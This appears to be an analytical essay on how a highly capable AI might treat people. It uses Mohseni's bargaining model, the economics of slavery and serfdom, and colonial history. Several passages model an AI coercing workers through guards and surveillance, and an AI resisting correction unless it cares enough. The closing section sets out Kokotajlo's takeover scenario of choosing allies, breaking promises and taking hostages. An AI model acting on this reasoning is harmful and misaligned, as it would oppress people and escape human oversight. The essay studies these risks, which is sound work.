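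The AI's output depends on its capability, κ (how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources), and its independence, θ. If people get enough to keep up their work, institutions and infrastructure, the AI produces κ(1 − x). If they get less, it produces only a fraction θ of that.

Suppose κ is 100, θ is 0.5, and people need a share of 0.05 to keep working. If the AI leaves them 0.05, it produces 95. If it leaves them 0.04, they stop working and it produces 48. If it takes everything, it produces 50. So an AI interested only in its output would leave people either enough to keep working or nothing.

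The model has three remaining parameters. The AI's degree of care, α, is the weight it puts on people's payoff, with the remaining 1 − α on its own output. If α = 0, the AI has only instrumental reasons to leave people anything. People's cost of conflict, δ, is the fraction of their earlier payoff that they lose if bargaining fails, whether through fighting or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The AI's cost of conflict, γ, is what the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could ever produce.

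### When a deal can leave both sides better off

An AI that doesn't care about people gets θκ if it takes everything and (1 − x)κ if it leaves people a share x that keeps them working. It therefore gains from cooperation only if x is less than 1 − θ. People are better off than before AI only if x is more than 0.1. If a share of 0.1 is enough to keep them working, a deal can benefit both sides only if θ is below 0.9. If they needed a share of 0.3 to keep working, θ would have to be below 0.7.

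The AI's capability, κ, does not affect this condition, because it multiplies both what the AI gets with people and what it gets without them. An AI that needed people for a fifth of its output would give them as much as a fifth of its resources for their cooperation, even if it became a thousand times more capable. The deal ends if the AI becomes independent enough of people. At θ = 0.95, the AI would give people at most 0.05, which is worth 0.39 to them.

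More productive people can tolerate a more independent AI. With s at 3, people need a third of all resources, so θ can be at most about 0.67. With s at 100, they need a hundredth, and θ can be as high as 0.99. But if the AI is fully independent, no value of s is high enough, because anything left to people is a loss to the AI.

The damage people could do gives them some additional leverage. It raises the most the AI would give them from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. If the AI were fully independent, people would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its maximum output to stay above 0.632. Being able to destroy 20 units would be enough if κ is 100 (γ = 0.2), but not if κ is 1,000 (γ = 0.02). Mohseni doesn't count this as a mutually beneficial relationship even when the leverage is enough, because the AI would do better if there were no people. The figures below set γ to zero.

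### What bargaining power does to people's share

The two sides may not choose a mutually beneficial deal even if one exists. Suppose s is 10, θ is 0.5, people need 0.05 to keep working, and failed bargaining would halve their earlier payoff to 0.316. If it had to, the AI would give them up to half of all resources, which is five times what they need to match their earlier payoff. Applying the weighted version of Nash's rule to the model gives these results.

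| AI's bargaining power, p | People's share | People's payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Close to 1 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

A very strong AI pays people just enough to keep them working, even though it depends on them for half of its output. They accept 0.39 because they would get only 0.316 if bargaining failed. If they lost nothing when bargaining failed, they would refuse anything below 0.632, however strong the AI was.

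Bargaining also makes people worse off before the AI's independence reaches the limit of 0.9. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the other numbers stay the same, people's payoff falls below 0.632 once θ passes about 0.81. In an illustration by Mohseni, where s is 3 and all the AI's advantages grow together, people fall below their earlier payoff when the AI can produce about a third of its output alone, well before the limit of two thirds.

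Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62.3% of them, but an AI that didn't care about people agreed to one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely either outcome is. They do show a large gap, over a wide range of values, between how often such a deal exists and how often the AI agrees to one.

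Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced some of Nash's assumptions and derived a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When Mohseni tried this rule on 512 combinations, 39% had a mutually beneficial deal without care, compared with 36% under Nash's rule. A rule that gives both sides the same absolute gain raised the share to 59%, but it compares the two payoffs directly, so its result depends on the units used to measure them. The limit on independence is the same under every rule because it depends only on what each side would accept.

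### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, people can stay above their earlier payoff only if the AI cares about them. Suppose it also has nearly all the bargaining power, so it can choose how much to leave them. Each extra bit of resources it gives people costs it output at a rate of κ, to which it gives a weight of 1 − α. The same bit raises people's payoff at a rate of u′, to which it gives a weight of α. It keeps giving until the weighted gain no longer exceeds the weighted cost. People end up above their earlier payoff only if the AI still wants to give more when they have reached it, which requires

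α > κ/(κ + u′),

with u′ measured at the share that restores the earlier payoff. In this example that share is 0.1, and u′ is 10 × e^(−1), or about 3.68. The AI therefore needs a degree of care of 0.73 if κ is 10, and 0.996 if κ is 1,000. A more capable AI has to care more because the same share of resources would produce more of what it wants.

These values depend on the units used for people's payoffs. If we multiplied those payoffs by 100, so that 0.632 became 63.2, u′ would be 368 and the care required at κ = 1,000 would be 0.73 instead of 0.996, even though the AI and its behaviour were the same. So we can't tell from a figure such as 0.996 how hard it would be to build an AI that cares enough. In any units, though, the required care approaches 1 as κ grows with s fixed.

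More bargaining power would help people only a little here. An independent AI will accept a deal only if it prefers the deal to keeping everything. By leaving people 0.1, it loses 0.1κ in output and gains only the value it places on their 0.632. Whatever rule the two sides use to divide the gains, it will therefore accept only if its degree of care is at least 0.61 at κ = 10, or 0.994 at κ = 1,000.

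Training might also lead an AI to care about something people can measure, such as how satisfied they say they are, rather than their actual payoff. Mohseni treats such a measure as partly people's actual payoff and partly a constant that doesn't depend on what the AI gives them. If the payoff makes up half of the measure, an AI with a nominal degree of care of 0.9 acts like one with 0.82. If it makes up a tenth, the AI acts like one with 0.47, below the 0.73 required at κ = 10.

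### Suppliers who can undercut one another

So far people have bargained as one party, an advantage they may not have. Suppose an AI can't work at all without copper, and each of two identical towns could supply all it needs. Each town had a payoff of 0.632 before AI and would be left with 0.316 if it made no deal. If one town asks for a payoff of 0.6, the other can offer the same copper for 0.55 and get the whole contract. The first then asks for 0.5, and so on until the price reaches 0.316, where neither gains from selling. The AI's need for copper doesn't help either town, because the AI can buy all its copper from the other.

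Mohseni compares this with the wage models, in which a worker's pay falls to the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Here the replacement is another person. If one town could manage on less than the other, it could win the contract at a slightly better price, but its payoff would be no higher than what the other town would get without a deal.

The result would not hold if neither town had enough copper on its own, since the AI would then have to reach a deal with both. It would also not hold if the towns sold their copper jointly and neither broke the agreement. The people best placed to get good terms from an AI would therefore be the sole makers of some machine or material it could not do without. Electricians and drivers might be just as necessary as a group, but to get such terms they would need something like a union that covered nearly all of them.

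In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control what the AI depends on, such as chips. This group stays above its earlier payoff without any care from the AI until θ reaches 0.92, while the other 95% need a degree of care of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. But the example assumes that the majority has less than half the small group's bargaining power and loses four times as large a fraction of its payoff if bargaining fails. If the two groups were equal in both respects, the majority would also need no care at θ = 0.5. The small group would decide whether to share its gains, and Mohseni notes that governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

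Competition can also help people if several AIs want their cooperation and only one can have it. The AIs outbid one another until the winner gains nothing from the deal, which raises people's share to 1 − θ. At θ = 0.5, people get half of all resources, worth 0.99 to them. At θ = 0.95, they get 0.05, worth 0.39, even if a thousand AIs bid. AIs that are copies of one model might not compete at all.

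### Unequal partners in nature

Very unequal partnerships can last a long time. The one between cells and their mitochondria has lasted for more than a billion years. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction.

Mitochondria offer a good test of the claim about need. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, describe microbes that live where there is little oxygen. In some, the mitochondria no longer supply energy, but most of these microbes keep them because mitochondria also assemble small clusters of iron and sulphur that every cell needs. The gut microbe *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that let it assemble these clusters elsewhere in the cell, and it has no mitochondria. *Entamoeba histolytica* also seems to assemble them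 elsewhere but has kept a shrunken mitochondrion, probably because the mitochondrion makes a substance the parasite needs to form cysts.

This supports Mohseni's view that a partner may last only as long as it has a useful job to do, though it also shows that this can be a long time. When Karnkowska and Hampl wrote, *Monocercomonoides* was the only organism known to have lost its mitochondria completely. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* has since confirmed the same loss in two related species and dates the loss to about 100 million years ago. But microbes have to wait for a lucky transfer of genes, whereas an AI could look for the jobs that still required people and design machines to do them.

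Partners don't always separate in this order. Most plants get minerals from fungi in their roots and feed the fungi in return. *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants* reports that some plants seem to have lost the fungi when they evolved to trap insects, a better source of minerals. Another group lost the fungi first and began trapping insects later.

The larger partner doesn't always get the better terms, either. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models hosts and the microbes inside them, neither of which can live without the other. Microbes that take more from their host multiply faster than their neighbours, so microbes usually evolve to exploit the host, especially if they can spread between hosts or reproduce much faster than the host does. The host evolves to exploit them too, but often ends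 up no better off than before. Microbes evolve to serve the host only under narrow conditions. In this model, two partners can depend on each other completely without either benefiting from it.

AI systems can copy themselves and change much faster than people, which makes them more like the microbes than the host. But *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) describes a model in which either the faster-evolving or the slower-evolving species can take the larger share, depending on factors such as how many partners cooperate and how they reward one another. Biology therefore doesn't provide a general rule for how unequal partners divide their gains. The comparison is also limited because none of these organisms can make threats or plan ahead.

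More hopefully, an exploitative partnership could improve. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) conclude in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* that many partnerships between microbes and their hosts may have begun with the host exploiting the microbe, and only later become good for both. It is hard to know how often this happens, because Garcia and Gerardo (2014) found in *The symbiont side of symbiosis* that biologists have rarely tested whether the microbes benefit.

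Domestication is an example of the stronger partner controlling reproduction. Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines it as a mutualism in which both sides evolve together. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* reports that some scholars have asked whether grasses domesticated people, since people protect wheat and spread its seed. Judged by number of descendants, chickens have done extremely well, because there are many billions of them. But Mohseni's question is whether people would be better off. An AI that bred people in large numbers for its own purposes could meet the biologists' definition while leaving each person much worse off.

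According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, farm horses and mules ate the output of about 22% of harvested American cropland between 1880 and 1920, and animals in cities and mines ate the output of another 5%. Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* found that by the mid-1950s the remaining farm animals worked mainly with light equipment such as planters. Once machines had replaced the other animals, farmers could use the land that had fed them for something else. In the model, an AI that stopped needing people would similarly get back their whole share of resources, so the larger that share, the more the AI would gain by replacing them.

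### Growth and goals that can have enough

If AI made people productive enough, they could live as well as before on a tiny share of all resources, and an AI that cared about them only slightly might leave them that much. The formula for required care partly supports this. In this model u′ is s/e, so the required care depends on how s compares with κ. If s were a billion, people would need only a billionth of all resources, and at κ = 1,000 a degree of care of about 0.000003 would be enough. This is close to Christiano's argument that very slight concern for people might save them. But if κ also rose to a billion, the required care would return to 0.73.

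Mohseni accepts that the required care would stay below some level short of 1 if people's productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability. But productivity might not keep up. People need food, land and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal could keep finding better uses for the same resources.

A goal that can be fully satisfied makes more difference. If the value of the AI's output were capped at 1, the required care in the example would stay at 0.21 however capable the AI became. If the AI could also do everything it wanted with 90% of the resources, the other 10% would be worth nothing to it, and the slightest care would be enough. In Mohseni's calculations, no combination required a degree of care as high as 0.9 when the value of the AI's output didn't grow with its capability.

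The AI must care more about people if they also want to be able to correct it, which even an AI with a modest goal might resist. Suppose people with full control would have a 50% chance of correcting the AI, and that control makes up half of what they care about. An AI that has fully achieved its goal will then accept their control only if its degree of care is at least 0.5, or at least 0.67 if correction is certain. The AI must care more to accept better oversight, but the degree of care required doesn't rise with its capability.

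### What the model takes for granted

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it also becomes more independent, gains bargaining power, loses a smaller fraction of its output in a conflict and can impose greater losses on people if bargaining fails. Mohseni works out what would follow from these changes but doesn't show that they will happen. The claim that the AI would need to care almost perfectly also depends on the assumption that its goal is insatiable.

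The assumption about independence has the most support, though slow progress in robotics or a steady supply of new tasks for people could make it wrong for a long time. The assumption about the AI's losses is less certain, because people could use their own AI tools to do more damage, and a larger network of power stations and chip factories might have more weak points.

A more intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily have more bargaining power. An AI that expected a rival to overtake it in a few days, or that lost a great deal from each month's delay, would be in a hurry, which would weaken its position even if it negotiated very well. People who knew this could hold out for better terms while it still needed them. But an AI whose power was growing would have trouble convincing them that it would keep to those terms later.

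## What does the history of slavery and serfdom show about when forced labour pays?

An AI with most of the bargaining power could get people's work for very little. It might save even more by forcing them to work, as human employers did through much of history. Slaves were property, and owners in the American South whipped them, sold them and separated them from their children. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, counts 125 pages indexed under brutality and whipping in one collection of testimony from American slaves. Serfs owed a lord labour or payments and could not leave his estate. When economists ask whether forced labour paid, they mean whether it paid the owner, who took much of his gain from the workers.

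### Why plentiful land tempted owners to use force

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, asks why Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was fighting long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them estates, which brought in no income without peasants. But Russia had more land than its people could farm, and peasants were leaving the central areas for newly conquered land along the Volga.

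Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 40 to live. A landowner must offer at least 100 sacks to hire the family, which leaves him nothing if his land is no better than theirs. If the government gives all the land to a few owners, they still compete for scarce workers and bid the wage up to nearly 100. But if the government also forbids peasants to move, each owner can take up to 60 sacks from each family on his land.

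Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together, though any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, so most farms were family-sized. Domar found that the Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had made much the same argument in 1900, and the argument is now called the Nieboer–Domar thesis.

The thesis also implies that forced labour stops paying once land is crowded. As the population grows, each extra worker adds less to output, and the wage falls towards the 40 sacks a family needs to survive. A free worker then costs little more than a slave and is less trouble. The owner can free the slaves and live on rent, but the freed workers are very poor.

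Domar admits that a shortage of workers leads to serfdom only if the government is willing to act for the landowners. Plentiful land produces free farmers if the government leaves them alone, and serfdom can outlast the shortage that caused it. According to the encyclopedia article *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude*, large slave systems need a state that catches runaways and protects owners against revolts. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* models Domar's thesis formally, and in the model the outcome also depends on technology and on who initially owns the land.

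Domar and the other economists in this debate wrote about human employers, but some of their reasoning also applies to an AI. If people could live well on their own land, an AI that wanted their work would have to pay them at least as much as they could make there, and it might find it cheaper to use guards to force them to work. If the AI owned nearly all the land and energy, people would work for little more than their food, so it would gain almost nothing by using guards.

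### What happened after the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in the 1340s is a natural test of the thesis. Rogowski (2023), in *Exogenous Loss of Labor*, estimates that Europe's population fell by about two thirds between 1348 and 1420. Workers became scarce relative to land, so Domar's reasoning suggests that landowners should have coerced them more. This happened east of the river Elbe, where formerly free peasants became serfs. In most of western Europe, however, wages rose and serfdom ended.

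Domar concedes that his hypothesis does little to explain what happened in the west. He suggests that English landowners couldn't agree on what to ask of the government, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. He also wonders whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400. The hypothesis doesn't fit the east perfectly either, because Russian serfdom came two centuries after the plague first struck, when war and migration had emptied the central areas again.

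### How scarce labour can both encourage and discourage force

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers a model that can explain what happened in both halves of Europe. The model has one employer and one worker, who has no savings.

The employer first decides how much to spend on "guns", which means anything that makes refusing worse for the worker, including armed guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. The employer then offers a wage if the job succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets an outside option worth ū, minus the harm g that the guns do before the worker escapes. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level a, which is the probability that the job succeeds, but the employer sees only whether it succeeded.

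If the employer offers the most profitable contract, the expected profit is

a(Px − w) − ηχ(g).

Here x is the output from a successful job, P is its price and w is the wage paid for success. The last term is the cost of the guns. It rises faster and faster as g increases, and η is higher where law or technology makes force more expensive.

Making refusal worse by one unit lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit and still get the same effort. The employer pays that wage only when the job succeeds, so the average saving is a. It therefore pays to add guns until the cost of one more unit equals a:

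ηχ′(g) = a.

Suppose an employer pays g²/100 for guns that can do g units of harm. One more unit then costs about g/50, and the employer buys guns until that cost equals a, the worker's chance of success, so g = 50a. A worker who succeeds eight times in ten faces 40 units of harm for refusing, and one who succeeds four times in ten faces 20. An employer who wants more effort therefore also uses more force.

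It follows that an employer uses less force on a worker with a better outside option, even though more might seem necessary to keep them. Such a worker costs more to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort, and force then saves the employer less money.

A shortage of workers encourages employers to use force because it makes what the workers produce more valuable, but it also discourages force by raising the wages workers could earn in towns or elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the result depends on whether the value of the output or the wages elsewhere rise more. The numbers in this table are invented.

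| | Value of what a worker makes | Outside option | Difference | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 40 | 60 | |
| Prices rise more | 130 | 50 | 80 | Increases |
| Outside options rise more | 110 | 70 | 40 | Decreases |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the second row may describe eastern Europe, where towns were few and weak and western buyers wanted the region's farm goods, and that the third row may describe western Europe. They consider this reading plausible but do not test it.

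Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, tested the idea using three plagues that struck the Baltic region between 1605 and 1712 and killed far more people in some places than in others. Where workers became scarcer, landowners used substantially more coercion. The effect was larger where peasants had fewer outside options and employers faced less competition for them, as the model predicts. Jensen, Radu and colleagues, in *The Introduction of Serfdom and Labor Markets*, studied Denmark, which brought serfdom back in 1733 to stop farmhands from moving. Their evidence suggests that farmhands' wages fell sharply compared with those of other workers.

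### What the model implies for people working for an AI

In an ordinary labour market, people often do better with a more productive employer because it can afford to pay them more. In this model, a coerced worker does worse with such an employer, because it gains more from the worker's effort and so uses more force. An AI would therefore be a worse master than any human manager if it could get far more out of an hour's work and nothing stopped it from using force.

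Escape is also worth less when other employers use force. Suppose half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, the rest find free work worth 60, and each coercive employer's guns do 20 units of harm. The outside option is then worth 40 rather than 60, because a runaway has an even chance of getting 60 and an even chance of being coerced again, which is worth 20 (the same outside option of 40, less 20 units of harm). People who fled one AI would gain little if the neighbouring AIs were copies of it and treated them the same way.

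Cheap surveillance would make force cheaper, because an employer with good cameras needs fewer guards to stop people from leaving. If the cost of guns in the example fell by half, to g²/200, the employer would use twice as many guns for any given level of effort. It would also demand more effort, and so use even more guns.

Cameras could also change the relationship by letting the employer see effort directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that an employer who could dictate effort would use the same amount of force regardless of the value of the work or the worker's alternatives. The saving from each unit of guns would then be certain, so the employer would add guns until ηχ′(g) = 1. In the original example, the employer would use 50 units instead of 40 on the worker who succeeds eight times in ten. The employer would almost never have to punish anyone, because nobody would risk being seen slacking.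 An outsider who counted beatings could conclude that the workplace was humane, although its workers were under a greater threat than before.

In the model, coerced workers work harder, but the total welfare of employer and worker is always lower than it would be without force, so the extra work doesn't make force good for society. This is because guns cost money and only move welfare from the worker to the employer. An AI that gave no weight to people's welfare would count only its own, and could gain from force even as the total fell.

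### Why threats work badly for careful work

Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat effort as a single thing, but Fenoaltea distinguishes work that mainly needs exertion from work that mainly needs care. Fear can make a person carry more ore, but it is less useful for pruning a vine or setting a gemstone, because frightened workers make mistakes and angry ones can do damage that an overseer doesn't notice until later. In the silver mines of late colonial Potosí (now in Bolivia), unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were all free.

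The more valuable the things a worker handles, the more an owner can lose through carelessness or spite. Fenoaltea estimates that each American slave in 1860 worked with about $200 of easily damaged property, a quarter of the average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the improvements to the land that one slave tended had cost about five times as much as the slave.

A technician in a data centre may handle equipment worth millions of dollars. On Fenoaltea's reasoning, an AI that depended on such people would do better to pay them well. Irregular repair work, which needs a lot of care, is likely to be among the last jobs that robots take over, so the work an AI still needed from people might become harder to extract by force over time. This protection would be weaker for labourers who dug trenches or laid cable.

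Skill did not reliably make people free, however. Many American slaves were skilled craftsmen, and owners could motivate them with privileges or cash without freeing them. John McDonogh, who ran a brickyard and building business in Louisiana, let his slaves buy their freedom in instalments. He once refused $5,000 for a man who could buy his own freedom for $600, which leads Fenoaltea to suspect charity rather than business sense. Ordinary plantation slaves had no hope of such a deal. An owner who needs careful work has a reason to offer rewards, and an AI could offer them to people who were still not allowed to leave.

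Better cameras might also let an AI check whether workers are being careful, which would weaken Fenoaltea's argument. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give a different reason why force works poorly for skilled work. In their model, coercive employers use more force on workers who become more useful to them, so workers have a reason to avoid learning the job well, and even to sabotage the equipment. They benefit more from learning skills that would help them elsewhere. Even an AI that watched every movement of a repair couldn't easily tell what a worker might have learned but chose not to.

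Armed groups face a similar problem with recruits. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) describes a theory, developed with Bernd Beber, in which able people run away if a rebel group coerces them because they know they have good alternatives. In this theory, the group can use threats or tricks to hold only less able recruits. An AI that relied on force might likewise keep mainly the people with the fewest alternatives.

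### Was American slavery profitable?

In 1958 the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer calculated the return on buying a slave as an investment and concluded that slavery in the American South was profitable. Some historians used to argue that it was losing money and would have died out without the Civil War. Domar agrees with Conrad and Meyer and reports no good evidence that slavery was dying out on the eve of the war.

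Owners' complaints about the high cost of slaves can be misleading, because the market price already reflected the expected profit. Suppose a slave's work brought in $80 a year after upkeep, for many years, and other investments paid 10%. Buyers would bid the price up to nearly $800 and then earn about 10%, no more than from other investments. The large gains went to people who already owned slaves and could sell the slaves' children. Fenoaltea's figures imply that in 1860 an average slave cost about $800 and a prime field hand about $1,600. Buyers are unlikely to have paid such prices if they expected to lose money.

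Economists have disagreed about why slavery paid. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in 1974 that slave plantations were highly productive and perhaps efficient. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, slaves also produce a lot, but because threats can push them to work harder than the extra output is worth. This would explain why gang labour disappeared from the South after emancipation, which had puzzled Fogel and Engerman. If gangs had been productive because they were well organised, employers could have paid free workers to join them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think their account fits better with the work of Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, who studied what freed people did after the war.

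Even if free workers produce more, an owner may not want to free anyone. Domar compares what the owner would gain in output with what he would have to pay in extra wages. He frees a slave only if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s,

where P_f and P_s are what a free worker and a slave produce, W_f is the free worker's wage and W_s the cost of keeping the slave. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 70, while a slave produces 80 and costs 30 to keep. Freeing the slave would add 20 to output and 40 to the owner's costs, so he refuses, although the country as a whole would be richer. Economic growth doesn't reliably solve this, because it tends to raise free workers' wages as well as their output.

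An AI could likewise gain more from forced workers than from free ones, even if the forced workers were less productive. So we can't infer from the inefficiency of forced labour that a well-informed AI would avoid it.

### When machines are the alternative

Employers who run short of workers can also look for ways to do without them. Rogowski notes that many labour-saving inventions followed the Black Death in western Europe. Marczinek studied the plague of 1708–1712, which struck some parts of northern Europe and spared others nearby. The stricken regions began to export more capital-intensive goods and were still doing so half a century after their populations had recovered. An AI that built machines during a labour shortage might have no reason to go back to human workers when the shortage ended.

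But machines that do only part of a job can make forced labour more profitable. Eli Whitney's cotton gin separated the fibre from the seeds, and Domar says it made slavery much more profitable. Cleaning cotton had been slow, and once a machine did it, planters wanted far more people in the fields. An AI that automated the design of chips and factories could likewise make the work of mining quartz and installing machines more valuable, because the rest of production would be cheaper. The AI would then gain more both from hiring people to do that work and from forcing them to do it.

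An AI might be able to monitor millions of workers before it had robots to replace them, since monitoring takes little more than cameras and computing power. Manual work would then still be valuable, and workers would be easier to coerce. If AI had also taken over most office jobs, those workers might have few good alternatives. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, all three changes increase coercion. The AI would still have to catch runaways, and without robots it would need human guards or a government on its side. Raster's evidence from the Baltic suggests that people in this position would be safer if they had other employers or their own land to turn to.

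Once robots can do the whole job, the AI has no more reason to enslave people than Olson's hunter-gatherers had to keep captives, and no reason to hire them either. If a robot does a person's work for 20 a year, and food and shelter cost 40, the AI would lose money whether it enslaved the person or paid them enough to live on. In Domar's crowded countryside, people who produced little more than they consumed were still worth employing, because landowners needed somebody to work the land. An AI with robots wouldn't need them, so it might want the land without the people. The history of slavery is a poor guide to the long run mainly because no slaveholder could buy a machine that did everything a slave did.

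Slaveholders also needed a next generation of workers. Where they couldn't import more captives, they had a financial interest in children surviving to working age, and Domar expects owners who raised slaves for sale to have done very well. Where imports were cheap, as on many Caribbean sugar plantations, owners often worked people to death and bought others. Even the limited protection that this financial interest gave depended on owners expecting to need workers for decades. Thompson's argument that a patient AI would keep its slaves healthy depends on the same expectation. An AI that expected capable robots within ten years would have a reason to feed its adult workers until then, but a newborn who could start work at fifteen would never repay the cost of being raised.

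## What do colonial trade and unequal exchange show about dealings between unequal parties?

The history of European settlers in North America may be a better guide than slavery to what an AI with capable robots would do, because many settlers wanted people's land rather than their work. Yudkowsky uses this history in his essay on sunlight to point out that Ricardo's theorem doesn't imply that Europeans would get richest by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land.

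A writer on the same forum went further and claimed that Europeans hardly traded with Native Americans. A critic rightly objected that trade was extensive, pointing to the large trade in furs and deerskins, the colonists' purchases of land, and wampum, the Native shell beads that were once legal money in Massachusetts. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who is asking whether trade stayed more profitable than taking the land. Europeans and Native Americans traded for about three centuries, and by the end Europeans and their descendants held most of the continent.

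### Furs for kettles

European hatters made felt from beaver fur, and from the late 1500s French traders, followed by the Dutch and English, bought the fur in North America. The traders needed Native hunters to find, trap and skin the animals. Hatters paid extra for pelts that Native people had worn as robes, because wear rubbed off the long outer hairs. Traders also relied on Native guides, canoes, snowshoes and food.

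In return, Native people got iron kettles, axes, cloth and guns. In 1634 an Innu man in what is now Quebec told the missionary Paul Le Jeune that the English had no sense, because they gave twenty knives for one beaver skin. The English could sell the skin in Europe for much more than the knives had cost them. Each side gave up something it could get easily, as Ricardo's theorem predicts.

Around the Great Lakes, the French were too few to rule. The historian Richard White calls this region the middle ground, and argues that the arrangement there depended on neither side being able to get its way by force. French governors gave their Native allies yearly presents and helped settle disputes among them. On Hudson Bay, Native traders who disliked the prices at the English company's posts could take their furs to the French, just as the people in Thompson's second game can move to a rival. The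 company paid more when French competition was strong.

Even then, the trade did serious harm. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, bought guns from the Dutch and in 1649 drove out the Wendat, who traded with the French and had fewer guns. A nation that refused to trade would have faced armed neighbours without guns of its own, so each nation had good reason to trade even if the trade hurt all of them over time. Hunters came to need gunpowder they couldn't make, and beaver became scarce where they hunted for export.

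### From trading partner to obstacle

Britain took Canada from France in 1760, leaving nations around the Great Lakes with no other European power to turn to. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back presents to them and restricted sales of gunpowder. The nations went to war in 1763 and captured eight forts. Britain then restored much of the trade and tried to keep settlers east of the Appalachians. Even without a rival buyer, the nations could still inflict losses on Britain for treating them badly.

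This became harder as the settlers multiplied. The British mainland colonies had about 250,000 people in 1700, including enslaved Africans. The United States had 3.9 million in 1790 and 12.9 million in 1830, while disease and war had greatly reduced the Native population. Britain, which still held Canada, backed some Native nations against the United States until the War of 1812 ended.

Most settlers wanted farmland rather than furs. In the South, the cotton gin made land in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi much more valuable, and planters brought enslaved people to work it. They did not need the land's Native owners as workers or as suppliers of deerskins.

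Trade also became a way to get Native land. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native people run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then be willing to sell land to pay what they owed. Two years later the Choctaw gave up about 4 million acres for $50,000, little more than a cent an acre, plus a small yearly payment. Of the $50,000, $48,000 went to traders they owed. American law let Native nations sell land only to the federal government or with its approval, so other buyers couldn't bid up the price.

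In 1830 Congress authorised the removal of the Native nations remaining in the East to land west of the Mississippi. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of 16,000 Cherokee died as a result. The Cherokee had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution, but being productive didn't protect them, because Georgia wanted their land rather than what they produced.

The fur trade in northern Canada was much the same, but few settlers could farm the land there. Native trappers went on selling furs throughout the nineteenth century and kept the use of most of their hunting grounds, even after the Hudson's Bay Company absorbed its main rival in 1821. The Canadian government began seeking large land treaties on the prairies in the 1870s, when it wanted farmers to settle there. It did not sign one for the Mackenzie valley, in the far north, until 1921, a year after drillers struck oil.

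This suggests that demand for the land mattered more than the loss of rival buyers. Losing a rival buyer worsened the terms of trade, but people lost their land on a large scale when others wanted it and were strong enough to take it.

### Could a small force take over?

Settlers outnumbered Native Americans by the time they took most of the land, but an AI might not have to wait until it outnumbered humans. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points to three men who won with small forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and conquered the Aztec Empire. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men.

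Kokotajlo argues that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He thinks Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso had better weapons than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better ones, and that they also knew from experience how to choose allies, when to break a promise and whom to take hostage. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the Inca emperor Atahualpa had some 40,000 men nearby and felt safe. The Spaniards ambushed him, collected a huge ransom in gold and executed him anyway. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might not need extraordinary technology either. It could advise one human faction against another and end up as the real ruler of the winning side.

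Barnett objects that disease was the main cause of the European conquest of the Americas. Smallpox reached the Inca before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* likewise attributes the fall of the Aztec capital in 1521 as much to smallpox as to Spanish arms and strategy. Barnett adds that most African societies, which had more resistance to these diseases, held off European conquest until the late nineteenth century.

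Kokotajlo replies that disease gave Albuquerque no such help, and that the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered even if disease had killed nine tenths of their opponents. Barnett thinks a society that loses nine tenths of its people is left with much less than a tenth of its strength, because it no longer has a working government or army. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the conquests.

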